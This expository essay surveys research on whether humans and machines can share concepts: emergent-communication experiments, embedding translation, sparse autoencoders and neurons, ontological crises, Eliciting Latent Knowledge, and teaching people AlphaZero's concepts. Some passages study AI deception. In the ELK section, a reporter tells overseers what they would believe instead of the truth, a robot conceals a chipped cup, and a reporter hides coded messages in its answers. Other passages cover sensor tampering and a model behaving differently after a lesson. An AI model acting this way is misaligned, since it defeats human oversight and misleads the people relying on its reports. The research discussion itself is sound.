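Each of these methods starts with at least some shared language. Oded Goldreich, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan studied communication without any in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (2012), where a user wants help from a server but doesn't know how to communicate with it. They proved that the user can still succeed under two main conditions. The server must be helpful, meaning that some way of communicating with it would achieve the user's goal. The user must also be able to sense whether the goal is being met, through feedback that turns negative if communication is failing and stays positive for at least one method that works.

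The user can then try every communication program in order of length, moving to the next whenever the feedback is negative. This works with any helpful server, whatever language it uses, but the search can be extremely slow. There are 2^(*k*+1) − 2 programs of up to *k* bits. At one second per program, trying them all takes 34 minutes for up to 10 bits, 24 days for up to 20 bits and 68 years for up to 30 bits.

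In general, no search method can avoid this exponential slowdown. A helpful server might do nothing until it receives a secret password of *k* bits, and a user with no clues might need 2ᵏ attempts to find it. Juba and Santosh Vempala later showed that for some simple goals, finding a way to communicate is equivalent to learning a rule while making a limited number of mistakes. The search can then be much faster if the user considers only a suitable class of rules. Such an inductive bias helps for the same reason it reduces the number of questions a robot has to ask about "fragile".

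The theory also works only if the robot can recover from failed attempts. A robot could tell whether it had handled a fragile cup gently enough by checking whether the cup broke, but if it had, the robot couldn't try another approach on the same cup.

Under this theory, communication succeeds when it achieves the user's goal, whether or not the two parties mean the same thing. The theory is therefore useful for parties as different as people and machines, but it also means that a misunderstanding can last indefinitely.

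### Agents that succeed without understanding each other

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) reports such misunderstandings in a simple game. One agent sees a light that is red or green and sends a signal. A second agent, in a separate room, receives the signal and opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one correct action, and both agents receive the same reward. They aren't told which actions are correct, and the sender never sees what the receiver does. The agents often swap roles, and each remembers which uses of a signal have earned rewards.

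Suppose the right response is to open the switch for red and close it for green. Two agents could settle on these habits:

| | Signal it sends for red | Signal it sends for green | What it does on hearing "ba" | What it does on hearing "du" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | "ba" | "du" | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| Agent B | "du" | "ba" | opens the switch | closes the switch |

When A sees red and sends "ba", B correctly opens the switch. When B sees green and sends "ba", A correctly closes it. They never make a mistake, although A uses "ba" for red and B uses it for green. If A assumes that B responds to signals as A does, it will be wrong about B and will also wrongly conclude that red calls for closing the switch, because A sends "ba" for red and closes the switch when it hears "ba".

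Kondylidis and colleagues ran the experiment 1,000 times. After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents received the maximum reward, but on average 51% of their successes were misunderstandings of this kind. In about 40% of runs, the receiver never did what the sender would have done in its place.

The misunderstandings caused trouble when a third agent joined. Average reward was still only 0.80 out of 1 after another 10,000 rounds. In the example, a newcomer who hears "ba" should open the switch if A sent it and close it if B did. Pairs that already used signals the same way could include the newcomer without this problem.

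Groups that started with three agents, A, B and C, who all played with one another, almost entirely avoided misunderstandings. Their average reward was 0.99, and the receiver did what the sender would have done 98% of the time. C must respond correctly to both A and B, so A and B have to send the same signal for red, and the same applies to every other pair. Two agents on their own don't have to send matching signals.

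A larger group is not enough to prevent successful misunderstandings if some members never interact. When the researchers split four agents into two pairs and let each agent play only with the other pair, about half the runs again ended in successful misunderstandings. When all four could play with one another, average reward dropped to 0.68. The overall pattern was the same with unequal rewards and with three colours and three actions.

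These agents shared only signals and rewards, and no people took part. A robot's owner can usually see where it puts a cup, which makes reversed meanings much easier to notice. She may see less when a machine sorts files or negotiates with another program and she learns only that the job is done.

Adding a third party also solves only part of the problem. It exposes two agents who use the same signal in opposite ways, because the game keeps presenting both colours, but not a shared mistake about a case that never comes up. If the owner, her neighbour and the robot handle only wine glasses and casseroles, all three can use the word "fragile" without trouble, and the robot may still mean "glass".

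## Can a machine's internal concepts be translated into human ones?

A misunderstanding can last until a case exposes it. Someone with access to a machine's internal states can look for it sooner by trying to work out which states correspond to which human concepts and where the machine's concepts differ.

### Matching concepts by structure alone

Suppose the robot's owner thinks of cups and wine glasses as 3 units apart, wine glasses and casseroles as 4, and cups and casseroles as 5. Her robot has three unnamed internal concepts, also at distances of 3, 4 and 5. There are six ways to match her concepts with the robot's, but only one preserves the distances, so she could name all three without showing the robot any objects. If all the distances were equal, all six matchings would preserve them, and she couldn't use the distances to choose between them.

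A matching can preserve every distance between concepts and still be wrong. Suppose the robot represents casseroles as 5 units from wine glasses and 4 from cups, while the owner's distances are reversed. A distance-preserving matching would then pair the robot's cups with the owner's wine glasses and the robot's wine glasses with the owner's cups.

Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, tested how well this kind of matching could work on real data. They built one system of concepts from words that occur together in web pages and another from objects that appear together in photographs. They then randomly sampled up to 10,000 matchings for each number of correct pairs and checked whether the similarities in one system agreed better with those in the other when more pairs were correct.

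With 10 concepts, which can be matched in more than 3.6 million ways, the correlation between score and accuracy was only 0.16. It rose to 0.67 with 30 concepts, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300. Each extra concept adds a reference point for matching the others. Adding a third system, built from sound recordings, also helped, especially when there were few concepts.

The scores were much better at detecting large mistakes than small ones, so structure helps least with fine distinctions. Swapping two concepts from different groups, such as a pear and a violin, lowered the score by 1.31% on average, while swapping two from the same group, such as a pear and an apple, lowered it by 0.16%.

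Roads and Love showed that the right matching tends to score well, but not how to find it among the vast number of alternatives. Most of their tests also used labelled pictures and only concepts that appeared in both systems, so the two systems had already divided the world in the same way. A robot's concepts might have no counterparts among its owner's, and two concepts in matching positions could still have different boundaries.

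### Translating between language models

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model produces to represent a piece of text. Two models' embeddings of the same sentence usually look nothing alike. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, introduced a method called vec2vec that learns to translate between them without seeing any text in both forms:

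1. Each model encodes a million short passages, with no passage in common between the two sets.
2. Small networks convert both kinds of embedding into a shared format, and from there into either model's own format.
3. Another network tries to tell translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translators learn to fool it.
4. Further penalties encourage an embedding to return to its starting point when translated there and back, and encourage passages to keep their similarities to one another.

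The researchers trained the translators on web questions and Wikipedia answers. They then checked how often a translated embedding was closer to the right text than to any other. When the test text was similar to the training text, they compared each translation with 8,192 candidates.

| Translation | Familiar text, no translation | Familiar text | Tweets | Medical records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
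| Granite to GTR | 0% | 99% | 99% | 60% |
| GTR to E5 | 0% | 84% | 53% | 1% |
| GTE to Stella | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The perfect scores for GTE and Stella are weak evidence for the method, because those models' embeddings already matched without it. Both models use the same underlying design, BERT. The other two rows are more impressive, because the embeddings were useless without translation. Even 1% is far above chance for the medical records, but a score that low means that a translation that works on familiar text can fail on a new kind. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

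*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) argues that text models share so much structure that embeddings can be translated from one model to another without paired examples. This is a stronger version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations, in which each number in the new embedding is a weighted sum of the numbers in the old one. Translation also creates a security risk, because someone who stole a database of embeddings could translate them and learn what the original documents were about.

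The work above translates between models that learned from human text. Nobody can record a million embeddings from the owner's brain, so a person or another model has to interpret a model's states to translate them into her concepts.

### Breaking a network's state into features

One way to make those states easier to name is to train a sparse autoencoder, the kind of second network that Parisini and colleagues used to look for missing concepts:

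1. Researchers run a lot of text through the original network and record its state at one layer as a list of numbers, *x*.
2. The autoencoder converts *x* into a longer list of feature strengths, *f*, each of which is zero or more.
3. Each feature has a fixed direction. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results to get *x̂*, a reconstruction of the original state.
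4. Training adjusts the autoencoder to make the following total as small as possible:

   ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ*f*ᵢ

5. A person or a language model looks at the text that activates each feature most strongly and gives the feature a name.

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second rewards explaining each state with as little total feature strength as possible, and λ sets the second term's weight.

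The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on how many it may use. Suppose the robot encodes a glass paperweight as (1, 0), a porcelain cup as (0, 1) and a wine glass as (1, 1). An autoencoder with two features could learn "glass" and "thin" and describe the wine glass as one unit of each, for a total strength of 2. With a third feature, it could also learn "thin glass", a direction halfway between the other two, and describe the wine glass with a strength of 1.41. Its "glass" feature would then stay at zero for the wine glass, so "thick glass" would be a better name for that feature. Both autoencoders reconstruct all three objects perfectly, and nothing in the robot makes one description more correct than the other.

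Researchers found similar problems in real models in 2025. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. In one large example, the runs shared only about 30% of their features. Patrick Leask and colleagues found that larger autoencoders picked up features that smaller ones had missed, and that many features could be split into others. They concluded that sparse autoencoders do not find one correct set of basic units.

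A readable feature may not even show that the network has learned anything. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis that did not correct for the number of comparisons found activity that seemed to predict emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random, untrained weights. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty and testing it against specific alternatives. An untrained network is an obvious comparison, as it is for similarity scores.

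### Are single neurons readable after all?

Researchers turned to learned features because neurons, the individual units of a network, seemed too hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in Inception v1, an early image classifier, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons.

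In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and other researchers had misread this evidence. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, he now thinks the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats' faces and cars share. He also retrained Inception v1 with an improved design but the same size and data. At least 99% of the neurons in its last layer were then easy to interpret, compared with almost none before.

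Cammarata counts the positive and negative activations of each neuron separately in the language model Qwen3-32B. He estimates that about 90% of these have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks many neurons that seem to mix concepts have extended one concept step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

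Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and says the percentages depend on what counts as one thing. This is a serious limitation for anyone who wants to share concepts with a machine. The path from "iy" to "do it yourself" makes sense in hindsight, but someone who knew only that the neuron detected "iy" would not have predicted it. *Media Monitor* also cites two critics, Chris Potts of Stanford, who regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who says researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

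Other studies support parts of the argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with the features of a sparse autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a project at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and when a prompt asks who wrote one of the Gospels. The two Johns share only the name, but the neuron's effect is easy to describe.

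A whole prediction can be hard to read even when single neurons are readable, because it can depend on many of them. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, tests how many neurons are needed by keeping only the most active ones for each token and switching off the rest. In the parts of one model it tested, keeping about 8% of the neurons raised prediction error by 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 models need to keep the rise in error to that same level. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest needed about twenty times as many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although most of them represent related concepts.

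Naming a neuron also brings back the problem of underdetermination. If wine glasses, aquariums and microscope slides activate one of the robot's neurons most, both "glass" and "thin" fit. The owner would have to test the neuron on the porcelain cup or the paperweight to choose between them. Even an accurately named neuron may not be the best detector of its concept. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

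### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

A translation can also stop working when the machine changes how it describes the world. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers a machine whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its old goal may no longer determine which situations are better. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

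He proposes finding a map φ from states in the new ontology to states in the old one. The machine can then value each new state according to the old states it corresponds to:

*U*_new(*s*) = average of *U*_old over the old states that φ assigns to *s*

His program chooses φ and a map in the opposite direction so that each ontology can reproduce the other's predictions about what the machine will observe and what its actions will do. This method also matches by structure, using the results of actions as extra evidence.

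In his example, a machine's goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor, which it models as having four places. It can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then learns that the corridor has five places. The best map the program found matched the new ends with the old ones, so the machine would still go to the right-hand end. The map matched the new middle place about equally with the old second and third places. If the goal had been to stand in the third place, the new fourth place would have a value of 1 and the middle place about 0.5. That result is reasonable, but a programmer might have meant something else by "third".

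De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation to use on a large ontology. A programmer could avoid the need for translation by defining the goal in terms of the machine's sensor readings, which mean the same in every ontology. But the machine might then achieve its goal by interfering with its sensors.

### A translator that says what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hard version of the translation problem, in which sensors can mislead people. A machine guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and people approve the actions whose predicted video looks good. A thief could replace the diamond with a convincing fake, or make the camera show an old picture. If the predictor forecasts the video correctly by predicting the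 theft, it contains the information that the diamond is gone, but the video doesn't show this.

The obvious solution is to train a "reporter" that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply the right answers only for cases they understand, so the reporter has to generalise from those cases to harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that training might produce. A direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is in the room. A human simulator instead works out what a person would conclude from the video.

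| What happens | Predicted video | Used in training? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A clumsy thief takes it | Empty stand | yes | "No" | "No" |
| A skilled thief takes it and fools the camera | Diamond | no | "No" | "Yes" |

When the human labels are all correct, the two reporters give the same answers on every training case, so the training data can't distinguish them. Labeling mistakes favor the simulator. If a hidden theft fools the labelers on 5 of 1,000 videos, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 995.

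A household robot could have the same fault. Suppose it chips a cup and puts it back with the chip facing the wall. If its owner asks whether the cup is intact, a translator would answer no, but a simulator would answer yes, because she would believe the cup was intact if she looked in the cupboard.

### Remedies and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues consider ways to favour the translator, and try to imagine a predictor that would defeat each one.

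| Remedy | Why it might help | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| A person plans a theft and labels the video | She knows about a trick that a viewer might miss | The reporter simulates a viewer who checks every trick people know, but misses tricks that only the machine understands |
| AI systems help people learn more before labelling | People can label harder cases | Training a network may produce knowledge more cheaply than any process people can follow |
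| People adopt the model of the world that predicts best | They no longer know less than the machine | That model may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" |
| Prefer simple reporters | A simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | Translation may be even more complicated if the predictor is large enough |
| Prefer fast reporters | A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out | Simulating a person may still be faster if the predictor is huge |
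| Prefer reporters that use early stages of the predictor's calculation | A translator doesn't need the finished video | A thief disables the camera before deciding whether to steal, so what people will believe is settled before what is true |
| Check answers for consistency across cases | A simulator may report an obvious theft but not a nearly identical hidden one | The reporter learns to give answers that pass the checks |

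A preference for simplicity can work as a remedy when the predictor is small but fail when it is large. Suppose a simulator of human reasoning takes 1,000 lines of code, and a translator needs one line for every ten variables in the predictor. With 5,000 variables, the translator takes 500 lines, so the preference selects it. With 50,000 variables, the translator takes 5,000 lines, so the preference selects the simulator.

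The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, then offered prizes for better ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. One proposal was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly when the world changes only a little. For example, a series of thieves might each put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, each faster than the last, until one does it between two frames. A simulator's answer would then suddenly switch from "no" to "yes", although the theft was almost the same. But the proposal has to measure small changes by the predictor's internal state, which might resemble a list of sentences. Adding "not" to a sentence barely changes the list but reverses the sentence's meaning.

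Another proposal was to reward a reporter if its answers help a second AI system with some task, since true answers should be useful. But the reporter could also get the reward by hiding coded information in its answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.

These counterexamples don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues reject a remedy if it fails for any plausible predictor, because they want a method that still works for machines far more capable than people. They also restrict the problem to questions with clear answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. For other questions, such as whether a laptop is "fragile", even a perfect translator might find nothing in the robot that settles the answer.

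"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats messy mismatches, in which a machine's internal states don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise, as the most worrying kind. If Cammarata is right, these may be less common in current models than the paper suggests. An engineer who found a neuron for "diamond in the vault" could check whether the reporter depends on it. She would still have to establish that the neuron tracks the diamond rather than the picture of it. For that, she would need cases where the picture is misleading and she knows whether the diamond is there.

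In 2021 Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists. The 2026 paper *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is more pessimistic. Its warning about training that fits several goals applies to the two reporters.

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of breaking models down completely into readable parts. The team now prioritises work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including monitoring models' internal activations for misbehaviour that their written reasoning doesn't reveal. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

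A monitor of this kind should be easier to build than a general translator because it doesn't have to answer every question about the world. But if its designers can test it only on misbehaviour people have already discovered, they can't tell whether it detects misbehaviour in general or only the kinds that people notice.

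## Can people learn concepts that only the machine has?

Some of a machine's internal states may not correspond to any concept people already have, so no translation into familiar words will be accurate. People would have to learn new concepts to understand those states. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people should learn such concepts and will need new words to do so.

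Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim give an example from 2016, when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game surprised experts, and the program went on to win. They suggest that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that people hadn't thought of. But people can't tell from a single move where else the pattern applies, just as they couldn't tell from one wine glass what else is "fragile".

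In the talk *Alignment and Interpretability*, Kim (2023) compared teaching people a machine's concepts to explaining the Korean word "jeong", which means an affection between liking and love that is never romantic and takes time to grow. An English speaker can learn the concept, but only with a lot of background about Korean culture.

A new word can also stop people from assuming they already understand a concept. In 2017, OpenAI researchers named part of a network the "sentiment neuron" because its activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. The name suggests the neuron sorts texts as a person would, which may be wrong in ways nobody has checked.

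Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that a machine's concept may have a long description in ordinary words, but point out that people would find it hard to talk about houses if they had to describe one each time instead of using the word. They also argue that the gap between human and machine concepts won't close by itself as models improve, because machines that surpass people may develop more concepts that people lack.

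Evidence from chess supports both sides. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) shows that researchers could read many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, although it had never seen a human game. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers. The deeper layers may contain unfamiliar concepts, or they may just drop information the network no longer needs to choose a move.

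### Finding new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search program that looks ahead through possible moves. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lacked, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They treated each concept as a direction in the network's internal numbers, and searched for useful directions in four steps:

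1. **Choose difficult positions.** They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that AlphaZero had learned late in its training.
2. **Compare lines of play.** For each position, they compared the moves AlphaZero planned to play with weaker continuations it had considered. They looked for a direction that scored the chosen line at least as high at every step.
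3. **Test whether another network can learn the concept.** They trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept, then tested it on new ones. The earlier version had to start out choosing the same move as the final version less than 20% of the time. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. **Test whether the concept is new.** They tried to rebuild each direction from the main patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

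The condition in the second step is

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

where *v* is the direction, and *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's internal states at step *t* of the chosen and rejected lines. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and was (3, 1) in the chosen line and (1, 2) in the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) would qualify because it scores them 3 and 1, but (0, 1) would not, because it scores them 1 and 2. The method also favours directions that use few of the network's numbers.

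About 17 in every 1,000 concepts passed both tests. The last test measures novelty only indirectly, because players may know an idea that rarely appears in their games.

### What did the grandmasters learn?

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

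| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Players usually count this as losing nine points of material for six, and normally do it only for an immediate gain. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

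Scores rose for eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 and call the gain statistically significant. But if each concept counts as one measurement, their count of rises and falls implies a standard error of at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

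A bigger weakness is that the paper describes no control group. The players may have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, or because AlphaZero's solutions prompted them to look for stranger moves in general. Schut and colleagues think the second explanation is less likely for world champions, who routinely look for unusual ideas. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. They made a similar comparison for the student network, which improved much less when trained on random positions.

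The study is therefore some evidence that experts can learn to choose moves more like AlphaZero's, but weaker evidence that they learned the particular concepts. The experts never received a name or description for any concept, and even Schut and colleagues found it hard to say exactly what two puzzles for the same concept had in common.

### Teaching a language model a new word

A language model offers another possibility, because people can ask it what a concept means. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this with Gemma 3 4B, a small language model:

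1. They added a made-up word to the model's vocabulary. Like every other word, it had an embedding, which began as a copy of an unrelated word's embedding.
2. They added a request such as "Give me a [new word] answer" to 700 questions, and paired each question with answers that showed the concept and answers that didn't. For one word, the right answers were a single sentence long.
3. They adjusted only the new embedding, so that the model became more likely to give the right kind of answer. The rest of the model stayed frozen, so it behaved exactly as before whenever a prompt didn't contain the word.
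4. They asked the model for synonyms of the word, and for longer descriptions of it.
5. They replaced the new word in the request with a synonym or description, and checked whether the model still gave the right kind of answer. They call this plug-in evaluation.

They measured how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each version closed:

share of gap closed = (new score − normal score) / (training score − normal score)

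For example, the model's normal answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. A word that reduced the average to 22 would close half the gap.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
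| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

A score above 100% means that the model showed the concept even more strongly than the training examples did.

The long descriptions usually worked well, but Gemma didn't write them alone. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model summarised the answers. The stronger model could therefore pick up a concept from the style of Gemma's answers as well as from their content.

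Some of the synonyms made little sense to people but still worked. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. In an earlier, informal test, Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, 65% of the way to a single sentence. A "lack" recipe for tiramisu included the instructions "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." The word also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median answer fell from 37 sentences to 4.

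The synonyms may also reflect a word's starting point more than its new meaning. The embedding for short answers started as a copy of "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it included "exact", "precise" and "accurate" itself. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms included "solitary" and "lone". Asking for a "precise" answer made answers shorter, but "solitary" and "lone" had almost no effect.

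Plug-in evaluation tests whether a description works on a model, but a description that works may still not inform a person. For example, "lack" passes the test reasonably well, but someone who read it would probably not guess that it meant "brief".

Most of these words stood for concepts people already had. In their earlier paper, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim had tried the reverse, making a word for a concept of the machine's. They had a Gemma model score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a new word on the difference between the best and the worst. When they used the word to ask for extremely "good" answers, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" ones. A "good" tiramisu recipe used effusive language, and the "not good" answer was a refusal to give one. This gives people a clue about what Gemma prefers, although the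 difference in scores is small.

The later paper also trained a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer, a property people have no everyday word for. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word and 28% of the time when given five examples instead. The word could therefore convey one machine's concept to another. The researchers didn't test whether people could learn to recognise such answers.

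### Can networks pass concepts to one another?

*A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called CATS Net that represents each concept as a code of 20 numbers. One part of the network turns the code into multipliers. Another part uses them to strengthen or weaken features of a picture, then outputs yes or no. Given the code for "apple", for example, the output is whether the picture shows an apple. Training alternates between improving the network and improving the codes.

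The researchers then tested whether one network could teach another a concept by sending only a code for it. They trained a teacher on 100 categories of pictures and a student on 99 of them. Since the two had developed different codes, a third network learned to translate the teacher's codes into the student's. The teacher sent its code for the missing category. Across 100 such pairs, each with a different category missing, students judged pictures of the new category with 73% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

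Codes derived from human data worked about as well. Networks trained on codes based on how people use words were 75% accurate at recognising a category they had never seen. Networks trained on codes based on people's similarity judgements were 70% accurate.

The networks' codes resembled human concepts only loosely. Guo and colleagues combined 30 networks' measures of how similar concepts are and compared the result with two models of human concepts. The correlation was 0.29 with a model based on people's similarity judgements and 0.14 with one based on 65 aspects of meaning. For single networks, both correlations averaged below 0.1. The codes' correlation with activity in people's visual cortex was 0.04, against a noise ceiling of 0.25, but even the model based on people's judgements reached only 0.056.

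CATS Net illustrates why people are harder to teach than networks. A student network can use a new code of 20 numbers at once, but a person would learn nothing from those numbers. People need examples, words and a chance to ask questions. CATS Net handled only concrete things that people had already named, so it doesn't show that networks can share concepts people lack.

### A machine that teaches its user

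Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose that the machine should do the teaching. In agentic interpretability, a language model infers what its user knows and misunderstands, and uses this over a long conversation to help the user understand the model. They imagine a chess program that detects that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slower plans, and creates puzzles to teach an unfamiliar concept one step at a time. The paper's examples are hypothetical, and it does not test the proposal in an experiment.

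The main test is whether a person can predict how the machine's concept applies to new cases. The person sees a case *x* and guesses *f*(*x*), the machine's own classification of it. When nobody can obtain that classification directly, researchers could instead measure whether the lesson helps the person with a task, such as winning more chess games.

The choice of test cases matters a great deal. Suppose the household robot has a concept that its owner calls "vorp". It covers every thin object in the house except the two that are also hollow and heavy, the aquarium and a large porcelain vase. If she wrongly concludes that "vorp" means "thin", she will still predict 14 of the 16 objects correctly, or 88%. Only her predictions for the aquarium and the vase can show whether she has learned anything new. If the robot knew she was thinking of "thin", it could teach with those two and keep similar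 objects for the test.

Conversations also vary from person to person, which makes experiments expensive and hard to repeat. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-ins for people during development. But "lack" worked on both Gemma and Gemini, so an explanation might work on a model but confuse a person. Researchers would still need to test the final method on people.

### Can a good explanation mislead?

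A clear explanation can leave someone confident about a concept she has not learned. If the robot says that vorp things are "delicate and easy to hold by the edge", its owner may think she understands and still be wrong about the vase. The explanation might also be wrong about the robot itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that models often don't know why they behave as they do, much as native speakers may be unable to explain the grammar of their own language.

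People can find an explanation convincing even when it contains almost no information about what the network has learned. Kim demonstrated this danger with pictures that are supposed to show which pixels influenced an image classifier. Pictures from a trained network looked almost the same as pictures from one with random weights. Kim swapped the two during a talk and told the audience that they hadn't noticed.

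The prediction test offers some protection, especially if people also state how confident they are. Suppose the owner says she is 90% sure of each answer about a new set of objects but gets only 60% right. Her score would show both her and the robot that the lesson had failed, however clear it seemed. The test works less well if a model deliberately misleads its user, because it could behave as described during the lesson and differently later. For high-stakes uses, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues therefore recommend methods that inspect a model's internal states instead of relying on its cooperation. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing those states during a conversation and checking whether the model's explanations still fit.

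### Are some concepts too complicated for people?

A concept might also be true, useful and honestly explained but too complicated for anyone to learn. According to Kim, AlphaZero had some concepts that none of the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues had warned in an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), that the knowledge hidden in such systems may be hard to understand or learn from. One reason may be that, as Griffiths points out, people's concepts suit the limits of human minds.

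The grandmasters' results can't show how common such concepts are, because the researchers removed nearly all the candidate concepts before the players saw any. The grandmasters also had little time to learn. Schut and colleagues suggest that players might learn more if they had unlimited time and could try their own moves and see how AlphaZero responded.

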